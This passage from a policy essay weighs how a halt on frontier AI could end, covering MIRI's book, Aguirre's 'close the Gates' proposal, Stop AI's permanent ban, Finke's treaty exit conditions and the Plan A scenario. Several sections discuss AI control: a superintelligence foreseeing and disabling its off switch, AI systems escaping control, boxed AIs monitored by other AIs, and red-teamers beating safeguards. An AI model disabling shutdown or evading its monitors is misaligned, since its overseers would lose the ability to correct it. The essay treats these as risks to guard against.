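Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that someone would get around the ban. They also don't want it to last forever. They guess that holding humanity at its present level would require "draconian control" of what people think and do, and they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

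The best plan Yudkowsky and Soares can think of is to buy time for biotechnology to make some humans much more intelligent. They think the main obstacle to alignment is that scientists normally work by trial and error, which is impossible if the first failure is fatal. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they give the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity mostly by thinking about limited evidence, decades before clocks on satellites showed the effects it predicts. They hope people with greatly enhanced intelligence could solve alignment in the same way, on the first attempt.

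*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* calls the project of keeping up with AI "doomed", but says that smarter humans might still find a way out.

This plan gives people something to do during a halt besides wait for the existing field to succeed, but it could easily take longer than the halt lasts. One method is germline engineering, or making heritable genetic changes. If researchers need ten years to develop a safe and effective technique, the first children need 25 years to grow up and train, and their research takes another ten, the plan takes 45 years. An agreement that survives for 20 years on average, as in the earlier example, has only about a one in ten chance of lasting that long. For an even chance, it would have to survive for about 65 years on average. Enhancing adults would save the years of growing up, if it could produce a large enough effect.

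Yudkowsky and Soares say the necessary technology is already beginning to be available, but early tools are a long way from producing a generation of exceptional researchers. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter describes germline engineering as a hope "on the scale of decades". Another, who works on germline engineering, reports that editing is becoming more efficient but still thinks the people now working on alignment are the most likely to solve it. He supports germline research partly because he worries that a pause could begin with no plan for using the time.

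Some ways of enhancing people could also speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI researchers might exploit half-understood findings about how the brain stores information before biologists could finish their work. Scher and colleagues leave open the possibility of restricting research on brain-inspired AI if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A halt might therefore have to limit some of the research that was supposed to end it. Genetic enhancement seems to carry less of this risk, because it could work without anyone knowing how the brain encodes thoughts.

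Even successful enhancement wouldn't end the halt by itself. The enhanced researchers might solve alignment, but officials of ordinary intelligence would still have to decide whether to believe them. Those officials could hire experts to check a mathematical proof, but would find it much harder to check an argument that rested on the researchers' judgement. If these far more capable researchers also failed, that would be better evidence that the problem is impossible than another few decades of failure by the existing field. Enhancement looks like a possible way to meet an exit condition, but on the assumptions above, it is too slow to do so in practice.

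### Stopping first and deciding later

Other advocates would wait until AI development has stopped to decide whether to restart it. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) appealed in November to everyone building frontier AI to walk away from the work. He thinks a pause would give people time to determine "whether and under what conditions" they could safely develop more general capabilities. The word "whether" leaves open the possibility that they never could. Barnett and Scher likewise think that most decisions about what to do during a long halt can wait, because by then more people would be working on the problem and there would be more political will.

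Some campaigners compare halting AI to fighting a house fire, in which people put out the flames before deciding whether to use the stove again. The comparison is a persuasive argument for urgency. People who disagree about the proper role of AI could also agree to stop, even if they would never agree on terms for restarting. But everyone can see when a fire is out. A halt on AI would have no such clear end point, so it would continue unless the parties agreed on terms for restarting.

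Putting off the decision about how a halt would end could also make it harder to get one at all. An international halt needs governments to join, and they will want to know how they could get out. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement on how a halt would end as a barrier to starting one.

Finke considers postponing only the exit conditions. Restrictions would apply immediately, and the parties would spend the first stage working out when to relax them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a partial precedent. Countries committed to research first because they weren't yet certain enough to commit to specific measures. A first stage would also show how the restrictions themselves affect safety research, which nobody can observe beforehand. Finke recommends limiting this stage to five years. This reintroduces a date, but as a deadline for agreeing on the conditions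 rather than for solving alignment.

### How safe is safe enough?

Whether a pause "until it is safe" can end is partly a value judgement. Scientists could estimate that a new system had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but society would have to decide whether to accept that chance in return for the benefits.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how the length of a pause depends on the chosen risk ceiling. In its mathematical model, the danger falls exponentially during a pause as research adds protection. The pause has to last long enough to keep the danger below the ceiling once development resumes, but end before the leader loses its lead over its rivals. In one example, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning to stay below the ceiling, while the lead allows only 12 months.

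Suppose that ending a worldwide halt today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each five years of research halves the risk. The risk would fall to 1% after about 17 years, to 0.1% after 33 and to 0.01% after 50, but it would never reach zero. Two governments could agree on all of these figures and sign a halt "until it is safe", yet disagree by 33 years about when to end it because one would accept a 1% risk and the other only 0.01%.

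Scher and colleagues have a good reply for starting a halt. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction is far above any risk society accepts from the nuclear industry, so nobody has to settle on an exact ceiling to know that the present risk exceeds it. For ending the halt, they would have world leaders weigh the risks and benefits, and so they concede that the decision involves a value judgement. Setting an end date or deciding not to halt also involves one.

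Experts given the decision would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable. Finke notes that governments might be more or less cautious than an expert council, or might give unemployment more weight relative to the danger of AI systems escaping control. They may be reluctant to join an agreement that lets the council overrule them. The terms of an honest open-ended halt would therefore at least specify who chooses the acceptable level of risk, even if the level itself were set later.

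### Can anyone hold it to account?

If a halt has no stated test for ending it, critics can never show that officials should have lifted it. The officials can always answer that the danger remains, and they may believe it. Finke warns that an agreement with no exit condition may continue after the parties have dealt with the risks.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), current provisions for stopping AI systems "almost entirely neglect" how to reopen them in stages on the basis of evidence. In its example of such a reopening, access to an Anthropic system returned in steps, ending with worldwide redeployment on 1 July 2026, after the company trained a filter that blocked a demonstrated way around its safeguards. That case had a specific fault to fix and a way to check the repair. Supporters of an open-ended halt would say that alignment has no comparable test yet, and that writing one too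 early could be worse than having none.

Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the original test its exit condition, the system could have passed shortly before outsiders showed that it was unsafe. Finke surveys several possible technical tests and recommends none.

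This is a reason not to lift a halt automatically when a system passes a test, but it doesn't excuse officials from explaining their decisions. MIRI's draft already provides for a review conference every three years, open to all parties, to check that the agreement is achieving its purposes. The preamble describes the aim as preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", so a party could use a conference to argue that conditions had changed. But the Executive Council would not have to adopt any recommendation or explain a refusal.

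The council could answer most of this objection without committing to a final test. At each conference it could publish its estimate of the risk, the level it would accept and the evidence that would change its position. Barnett and Scher also expect the range of permitted AI activities to grow as understanding improves, so the council could report which ones it had allowed since the last review and why it had refused others. If safety results improved over several reviews but the council permitted nothing new, critics could challenge specific decisions, though either government could still keep the halt in place.

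## The case for a ban meant to be permanent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt that ends when superintelligence becomes safe to build. Some campaigners go further and say nobody should ever build it. Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, takes this position without qualification. The positions of the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sound similar, but both men leave open the possibility of lifting a ban.

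### What they would ban

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three or has them only weakly. His examples include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. He thinks such tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI, though he concedes some cures would take longer.

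To maintain the ban, Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the model's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers of a system that was highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face only ordinary liability.

Finke cites an earlier text by Aguirre for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI. Aguirre's 2025 essay is milder. It says humanity may one day choose to build a controllable AGI, if that proves possible, or even let machines run the world if they would do it better and treat people well. He wants deep scientific understanding and an inclusive global discussion first. These loosely worded exit conditions resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute,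 co-founded by Aguirre, published seven months later. In August 2026, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, still urged closing the gates.

Stop AI calls for a permanent ban. Its undated proposal argues that no experiment can show that AGI will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". Governments would destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, beginning with anything trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They would then lower the limit for all neural networks to 10¹² FLOP, as a precaution against better methods. A modern phone can do that much arithmetic in about a second, and AlphaFold needed roughly 100 million times more. The number may be a mistake, since the proposal compares it with the speed of an IBM computer, which is measured in operations per second rather than total operations. Taken literally, the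 limit would outlaw most of the tools Aguirre wants to keep.

Stop AI also wants a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling AGI is impossible. A scientist who came to think someone had found a way to control it would no longer qualify to serve, so the agency could hardly ever conclude that someone had.

The group changed leaders in late 2025 and softened its tone, but *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reported in February that the group's goal was still a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence. In August one of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, began a seven-day jail sentence for blockading OpenAI's doors. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, she was still calling for a global ban on the race to superintelligence.

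Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, restated his view at a forum in Seoul in 2026. He said a halt should last "until you know how to control superintelligence" (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). He said this would effectively mean a ban, because he thinks humans cannot control something far more intelligent than themselves. He would leave existing AI in use and regulate narrow tools as little as possible.

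### From "uncontrollable" to "never"

The argument for a permanent ban needs four premises:

1. Nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, whatever method they use.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controls would be an unacceptable danger.
3. Its benefits would not justify the danger, especially if narrower tools can supply most of them.
4. Governments can stop everyone from building one.

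The argument for a permanent ban depends mostly on the word "ever" in its first premise. If the premise were only that nobody can control a superintelligence today, the argument would support a halt only until someone learned how.

Aguirre supports the premise with two analogies. A chief executive whose staff all worked a hundred times faster than she did could not keep up with them. A person in charge of a superintelligence would be worse off, like a fern trying to run General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow or direct what it did.

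He also appeals to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. In the law's simplest form, a controller has R possible responses to D possible disturbances. If no response gives the same outcome against two different disturbances, at least D ÷ R different outcomes remain possible. With 1,000 disturbances and ten responses, the controller can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than 100.

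But the limit from Ashby's law doesn't apply when one response works against many disturbances, as is often the case. Cutting the power stops a machine whichever of 1,000 things it was doing. A thermostat with two settings keeps a room warm without tracking the molecules in the air. Aguirre could answer that air molecules don't try to defeat the thermostat, whereas a superintelligence might foresee the off switch and disable it. That is a serious worry, but it depends on the system's goals and abilities, which we can't learn from Ashby's law.

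Other impossibility results have a similar gap. Rice's theorem, from computer science, implies that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave safely. But engineers need only one design that they can show to be safe, and programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will help extend these proofs to much larger systems. He writes that the impossibility of control only "approaches a mathematical fact", partly because the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics and partly because he still hopes for a general intelligence built by quite different methods.

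Whether a superintelligence can be controlled also depends on what "control" means. Yampolskiy's standard includes predicting a system's specific actions. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. A superintelligence is uncontrollable almost by definition under that standard, but so is a harmless chess program. A looser standard would require only that the system stay within set limits and allow people to shut it down. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

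AI companies hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who ends up caring no more about ferns than he did before. The comparison shows how errors accumulate. If each of 15 handovers has a 90% chance of preserving the original aim, the aim has a 21% chance of surviving them all. At 99% per handover, it has an 86% chance. The analogy is a good reason to demand very reliable handovers, but it doesn't show that they're impossible.

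The second premise can also be disputed, since a system that nobody controls might still treat people well. Aguirre allows for this when he imagines leaving the world to the machines. Stop AI answers that no one could be sure the good treatment would last. That is true, but Stop AI is demanding zero risk, which rules out superintelligence before anyone has looked at a design.

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to explain why the ban should be openly permanent. If control is impossible, a conditional ban would never end either, as long as officials judged correctly. A permanent ban adds protection against a mistaken approval. Suppose control is impossible and a council reviews the question every three years, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly declaring the problem solved. Over a century, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 28%. A permanent ban would have no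 such reviews, but it would also stay in place if control turned out to be possible. That drawback matters little to someone who is 99% sure control is impossible, but a great deal to someone who is 70% sure.

### Wanting permanence, accepting it and denying it

People who support the same ban can feel quite differently about it never ending. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. So did H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who asked why people couldn't accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. In the future H.F. described, humans would remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years and live for about a century each. Proof that AI was safe would not be a reason to give up that preference. In January 2024 H.F. added a note withdrawing the idea as unrealistic, but did not call it undesirable.

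Yampolskiy would let development continue if someone found a reliable method of control, but he expects that no one ever will, and he accepts a permanent ban as the result. MIRI would also accept a very long halt, but its forecast is less absolute. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) predicts a catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives "this decade", which leaves open whether people could avoid one later.

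Other supporters deny that a halt would be permanent, even though its terms make permanence easy to foresee. The data-centre moratorium, which Ocasio-Cortez's office calls temporary, is close to an example. The denial may be sincere, because a sponsor who expects Congress to end the moratorium soon would not think of it as permanent.

These attitudes would lead to different responses if a convincing safe design appeared tomorrow. Yampolskiy's stated position commits him to letting development resume, whereas H.F., before the change of mind, would have had no reason to allow it.

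### Is it misleading to ask for a pause?

Suppose a campaigner asks for a pause until scientists can control superintelligence, but privately believes they never will. Many listeners would assume from the word "pause" that she expects development to resume, and some might support her only for that reason.

The wording of a demand affects who turns up. In July 2026 the novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco that asked the head of every major AI laboratory to commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the demand's precision and wrote that he would have skipped a march about "AI BAD". The demand sets a condition for starting a pause but none for ending it, so people who wanted a two-year pause and people who wanted a permanent ban could both have honestly marched for it.

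The usual defence is that someone can honestly make a conditional demand while doubting that the condition will ever be met. A bank may offer a man a loan once he clears his debts, and the offer is honest if the bank would really lend him the money, even if its manager doubts he will ever clear them. Likewise, a campaigner who says "not until we can control it" has committed herself to supporting AI development if it becomes controllable, however unlikely she thinks that is. She would be deceiving people if she planned to find a new objection once the condition was met.

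This defence works well for "not until" but less well for "pause", which suggests a forecast as well as a condition. A campaigner can correct the impression by stating her forecast, as Yampolskiy did in Seoul. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, avoids the problem by not asking for a pause. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* calls for a worldwide prohibition and argues that merely slowing development would not reduce the threat.

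### People with other reasons to keep the halt

Many people who want AI stopped have worries that a proof of safety would not settle. Stop AI would let each profession vote to ban AI tools to protect its jobs, and it wants to abolish AI-generated images, video, audio and text, partly because they use artists' work without permission. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the underlying problem was "corporations running the world". The group now talks more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the resources AI consumes. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from a broad coalition, lists threats to childhood, family, faith and community alongside national security.

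In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes one of the groups' leaders, Phil Aroneanu, who wants a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake" in its future. Engineers might be able to meet the first condition, but the second can be met only through politics.

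Aguirre also expects AGI to concentrate power, displace workers and raise the risk of war even if developers solve alignment. Someone who shares those fears could reasonably want a halt to continue after scientists declared the systems controllable.

These motives make it easier to pass a halt and harder to end one. Suppose 60 senators vote for a halt "until it is safe", 40 vote against, and repeal needs 60 votes. Years later, everyone agrees that the safety problem is solved. If 25 of the original supporters cared only about safety, they join the 40 opponents and repeal passes with 65 votes. If only 15 did, repeal gets 55 votes and fails. The other 45 supporters can block repeal, even though they were too few to pass the halt on their own.

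Calling the halt permanent from the start would have warned the 15, who might then have voted no, while calling it a pause would have won their votes for something they couldn't later end. The 45 could also feel misled if an agency could lift the halt on safety grounds alone while jobs were still disappearing. A coalition can reduce this risk by writing its other demands into separate laws, so that a safety finding ends only the safety part of the halt.

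### What "permanent" means in law

The Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. But Congress could repeal that ban like any other statute. Miotti reports that Alex Sobel introduced a British prohibition bill in September 2026. Any later Parliament could reverse that prohibition too, by a simple majority.

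A conditional ban and an openly permanent one differ in who can end them. A conditional ban can let an agency allow development to resume once it finds that the conditions are met, without a new law. If the agency ignored good evidence that they were met, a developer could ask a court to make it decide. Under an openly permanent ban, a developer with the same evidence would have no grounds to sue and would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

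A permanent ban also depends more heavily on its definitions than a conditional ban does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower threshold than greatly exceeding humans at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. A court could therefore have to decide whether a permanent ban covered a product already in use. Under a conditional ban, an agency could approve such a system after checking it, but a permanent ban would require destroying it.

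Legislators who wanted to bind their successors would need something stronger than a statute. Amending the United States Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and undoing an amendment takes another amendment. Americans still repealed the prohibition of alcohol after less than 14 years. A treaty can make it harder for one country to abandon a ban, although the parties can still all agree to end the treaty.

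A later generation could therefore repeal any of these bans, but it might then have to rebuild the AI industry, particularly if governments had disbanded the companies and destroyed the models, as Stop AI proposes.

Yampolskiy's warning that there is "no undo button for superintelligence" favors a ban because people can reverse a ban but may not be able to reverse superintelligence. Aguirre similarly argues for waiting because humanity can still build these systems later if it learns how to do so safely. Both arguments are good reasons to ban first, but they assume that someone will be able to lift the ban, so they give less support to a ban that is harder to reverse.

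## The case that a pause without a reachable exit is badly designed

Banning superintelligence now and reconsidering later only works if someone can lift the ban. Some people who favour a halt, or would accept one, want its drafters to decide how it would end before it begins. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, supports an international agreement to limit frontier AI and has made the most detailed study of how one could end. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have written a scenario in which governments pause in the 2030s and then resume development. Jungpil Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, takes calls for a pause seriously but doubts that one will happen. They disagree on much, including how long a pause should last.

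These critics object to exit conditions that nobody has written down, or that nobody could recognise as met. They don't object to a long halt in itself, because an honest condition can go unmet if the technology stays dangerous.

### Why governments would want a way out

Governments are likely to change their views on AI faster than on most other policy issues. Finke therefore expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, and thinks they would be more likely to break one that left them too little control over their own affairs.

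Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty doesn't say how it ends, the parties can normally end it only by unanimous consent. One party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. There is a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify, but suggests one likely case is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. A government that signed an AI halt with no exit terms could therefore be giving every other member a veto over its AI policy.

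Supporters of an open-ended halt can reply that a right to withdraw, which MIRI's draft treaty includes, solves this problem. But withdrawal lets one country leave while the danger remains, rather than letting every country resume because an exit condition has been met and the danger has passed. Finke wants drafters to make that shared ending more likely and withdrawal less likely.

### What Anthropic left out

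Anthropic accepted the general point in June, when it wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Later that month Hahn objected, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, that the company had answered none of the three. He wrote that a pause without exit criteria is "merely a deferral", and asked what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would need to understand the inside of a model, and which institutions would have to exist before development could resume.

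He is right about lifting and adjudication, since Anthropic stated the pause's purpose but not the conditions for lifting it or who would judge whether they were met. Anthropic was more specific about triggers. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* identifies the trigger as recursive self-improvement, although Anthropic set no threshold for it. Anthropic's demand that other developers verifiably stop too is a condition for entering a pause and doesn't help decide when to end one.

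By September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Such evaluators could judge whether a pause's exit conditions had been met. But his proposal was for pacing development rather than halting it, and the evaluators would still need a standard to apply.

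An official target would mainly help the people who fund alignment researchers and check their progress, since the researchers would have plenty to do without one. If regulators announced that a detection method had to catch 99 of every 100 deliberately deceptive models, companies with idle staff would have a reason to pay for developing one. They would also have a reason to build a method that passed the test but failed on real systems. Finke suggests that companies start from the conditions they already set for releasing a model, which are necessary, and develop them into conditions sufficient for relaxing an agreement.

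### Why comply with a rule you can never satisfy?

A pause that can never end may also fail to deter cheating. Suppose a company that secretly trains a forbidden model has a 40% chance of escaping detection and gaining $30 billion. If inspectors catch it, it loses its place in any lawful restart, and that place would be worth $50 billion. Cheating then has an expected gain of $12 billion (0.4 × 30) and an expected loss of $30 billion (0.6 × 50) multiplied by the chance of a restart. If that chance falls below 40%, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and the threat of exclusion no longer deters the company.

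The threat of prison or chip seizure would still deter a company from breaking the pause, and a company that believed superintelligence would kill everyone wouldn't need deterring. A pause can therefore still work without a reachable exit, but companies have one less reason to comply, so it has to rely more on enforcement or fear of superintelligence.

### Finke's treaties and tests

Finke looked for precedents in eight agreements and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Four concern nuclear weapons or missile defence: START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the Vienna ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. START had a term of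 15 years, the naval treaty a minimum of about 14, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty an initial 25. The other five had no end date. The agreements' exit provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

Drafters of a pause meant to end when knowledge improves have few precedents to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention is a different kind of agreement, because its parties weren't waiting for scientists to make biological weapons safe. Treaties like it may work well without exit criteria, but that doesn't show that such a pause would.

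Finke assumes a cap on training compute, signed by the NATO countries and China, with reputation as the main reason to comply. He distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the cap, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement for good, and he expects a series of gradual increases. He judges conditions on four qualities, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks whether the risks have really been dealt with, even when interested parties try to manipulate it.
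2. Preservation of sovereignty: governments keep enough control over their own decisions.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: earlier agreements have used something similar with success.

He then grades seven types of condition.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
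| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deferral to a later specification | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and a few are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his discussion but medium in the table. He rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, yet warns that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a given harm.

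"Progress in preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only type with high accuracy, the quality Finke ranks first, but nobody knows how to specify it. Finke endorses neither of two possible versions. The first would require AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of their safety, which many people in the field treat as intractable. The second would require a capable model whose every output researchers could explain from a complete list of the concepts it uses.

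He recommends a combination instead. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or terminate it. A country could withdraw at any time over extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

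Finke bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. He imagines an outside country acquiring enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting construction. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. Deferral gets no grade for accuracy or verifiability because both depend on conditions that don't exist yet. Finke has designed a procedure for finding an exit, but governments would sign before knowing whether it would work.

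### How Plan A ends its pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, goes further and describes a pause that ends. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the scenario has the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

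Between the deal and the pause, AI keeps improving under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. This partly answers Dean Ball's objection that nobody can gather evidence about systems they may not build, since researchers would have expert-level AI to study. That AI would also do much of the research. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the expert-level systems needn't be fully aligned at first. They would work in secure data centres they couldn't escape from, while AI systems from other companies and countries watched them and reported anything suspicious to people.

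Alexander describes two decisions at the end. Once people were very certain that the expert-level systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans kept control of ordinary policy. The second decision, to build superintelligence, would require a higher standard of proof. It comes soon after the first in his scenario, but he calls the timing a convenience of the story. If the AI systems advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, he thinks they should have that long.

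The year 2040 is therefore a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed it in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). According to the interview's summary, the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it, while a billion trustworthy expert-level AI systems, thinking at 100 times human speed, might plausibly finish in a few years. On that estimate, the exit looks reachable only if people can first establish that those systems are trustworthy.

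Plan A also divides the power to lift the pause. Each country would regulate its own companies and monitor the others, with no global regulator. Raising the ceiling would presumably require the United States and China to agree, so a disagreement would prolong the pause. After the handover, the people deciding about superintelligence would rely heavily on advice from AI systems, and a mistake in the handover decision would carry over into theirs.

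Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, and he wants it to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Gan's mathematical model suggests a deal would hold for much less time than that. As compute grows during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's main example that happens after 18.9 months, while Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Jointly verified safety research extends the period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

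These figures depend on assumed payoffs and a rival that starts six months behind, so they don't show that Plan A would fail. But the scenario lets rivals catch up, and Gan finds that evenly matched countries have less time to respond. An exit that takes five years to reach would be useless if the agreement broke down in the second year.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of being adopted, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it is adopted. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that Plan S, an alternative that aims for a much longer halt, "might even be better".

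### Choosing a condition people can check

Drafters could instead pick an easier condition than solved alignment. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, suggests one in lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

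Inspectors could observe much of that. They could check whether governments know where the large chip clusters are, and they could run a drill to shut one down. A government could meet the condition by spending money and passing laws, without a scientific breakthrough. But meeting it would show only that people could stop the next stage of development, so it would be a poor reason to lift every limit. Anyone who expects the first uncontrolled superintelligence to be fatal would also want to know that someone would stop development in time.

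Other proposals would avoid a general halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that slowing AI is worthwhile. If slowing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research poses severe risks, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Finke raises the possibility of limiting dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, instead of capping compute. Nobody would need to lift a limit that covered exactly what is dangerous, but he concedes that nobody can yet specify those abilities well enough to stop developers from gaming the definition.

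### What a sunset clause does to the years before it

A sunset clause is the simplest way to guarantee an exit. Its critics say companies would wait it out, and they have a point. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $30 billion if it is ready on the day a pause ends, but nothing if the pause continues. If there is an even chance that the pause will lapse on a known date, the expected return is $15 billion, so the company builds. If the pause has no end date and a 5% chance of ending in any given year, the expected return from building for the coming year is only $1.5 billion.

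Leaving out the date wouldn't prevent a stockpile, though, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models for customers. Kokotajlo expects that by the time an agreement broke down, the world could have ten to a hundred times as much compute as when it began. Under Plan A, if the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began are destroyed, so that any new race starts from roughly where the old one stopped. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would reduce the benefit of waiting, but governments would have to accept losing some of their most valuable infrastructure just when they most feared falling behind. For a planned expiry, drafters could use a milder rule that kept new data centres under the old cap for a few years afterwards.

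A sunset clause can also end the halt while the danger remains. If solving alignment takes between 3 and 100 years, with each doubling equally likely, as assumed earlier, the chance of a solution is about 15% by year five and 24% by year seven. Finke's five-year deadline is for agreeing on conditions, so his agreement could end because of a failure to agree, but not solely because alignment remained unsolved.

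### When the parties disagree in year five

Deferring the exit conditions gives negotiators more knowledge, and Finke expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the risks become more apparent. A halt may slow that convergence, because nobody will see what stronger models do. Negotiators will also know more about their own interests. A government can't be sure at signing which test will suit its companies, but by year five it will know and will argue for that test. A party may not want the first stage to lead to an exit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), for example, describes a short pause as time to prepare for a stable, long-term moratorium.

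Suppose two governments have reached year five of an agreement like Finke's. The cautious one wants strict conditions for relaxing the cap, and the impatient one wants loose conditions. The numbers show how much each government values the possible results.

| Result | Cautious government | Impatient government |
|---|---|---|
| Strict conditions | 10 | 3 |
| Loose conditions | 6 | 8 |
| Halt lapses | 0 | 5 |
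| Halt continues without conditions | 8 | 0 |

The governments reach agreement whether the halt lapses or continues by default, but the default determines whose conditions they adopt. If the halt lapses by default, the impatient government rejects strict conditions, because a lapse is worth 5 to it and strict conditions only 3. The cautious government then accepts loose conditions to avoid getting nothing. If the halt continues by default, the cautious government rejects loose conditions because it prefers an indefinite halt, and the impatient government settles for strict ones.

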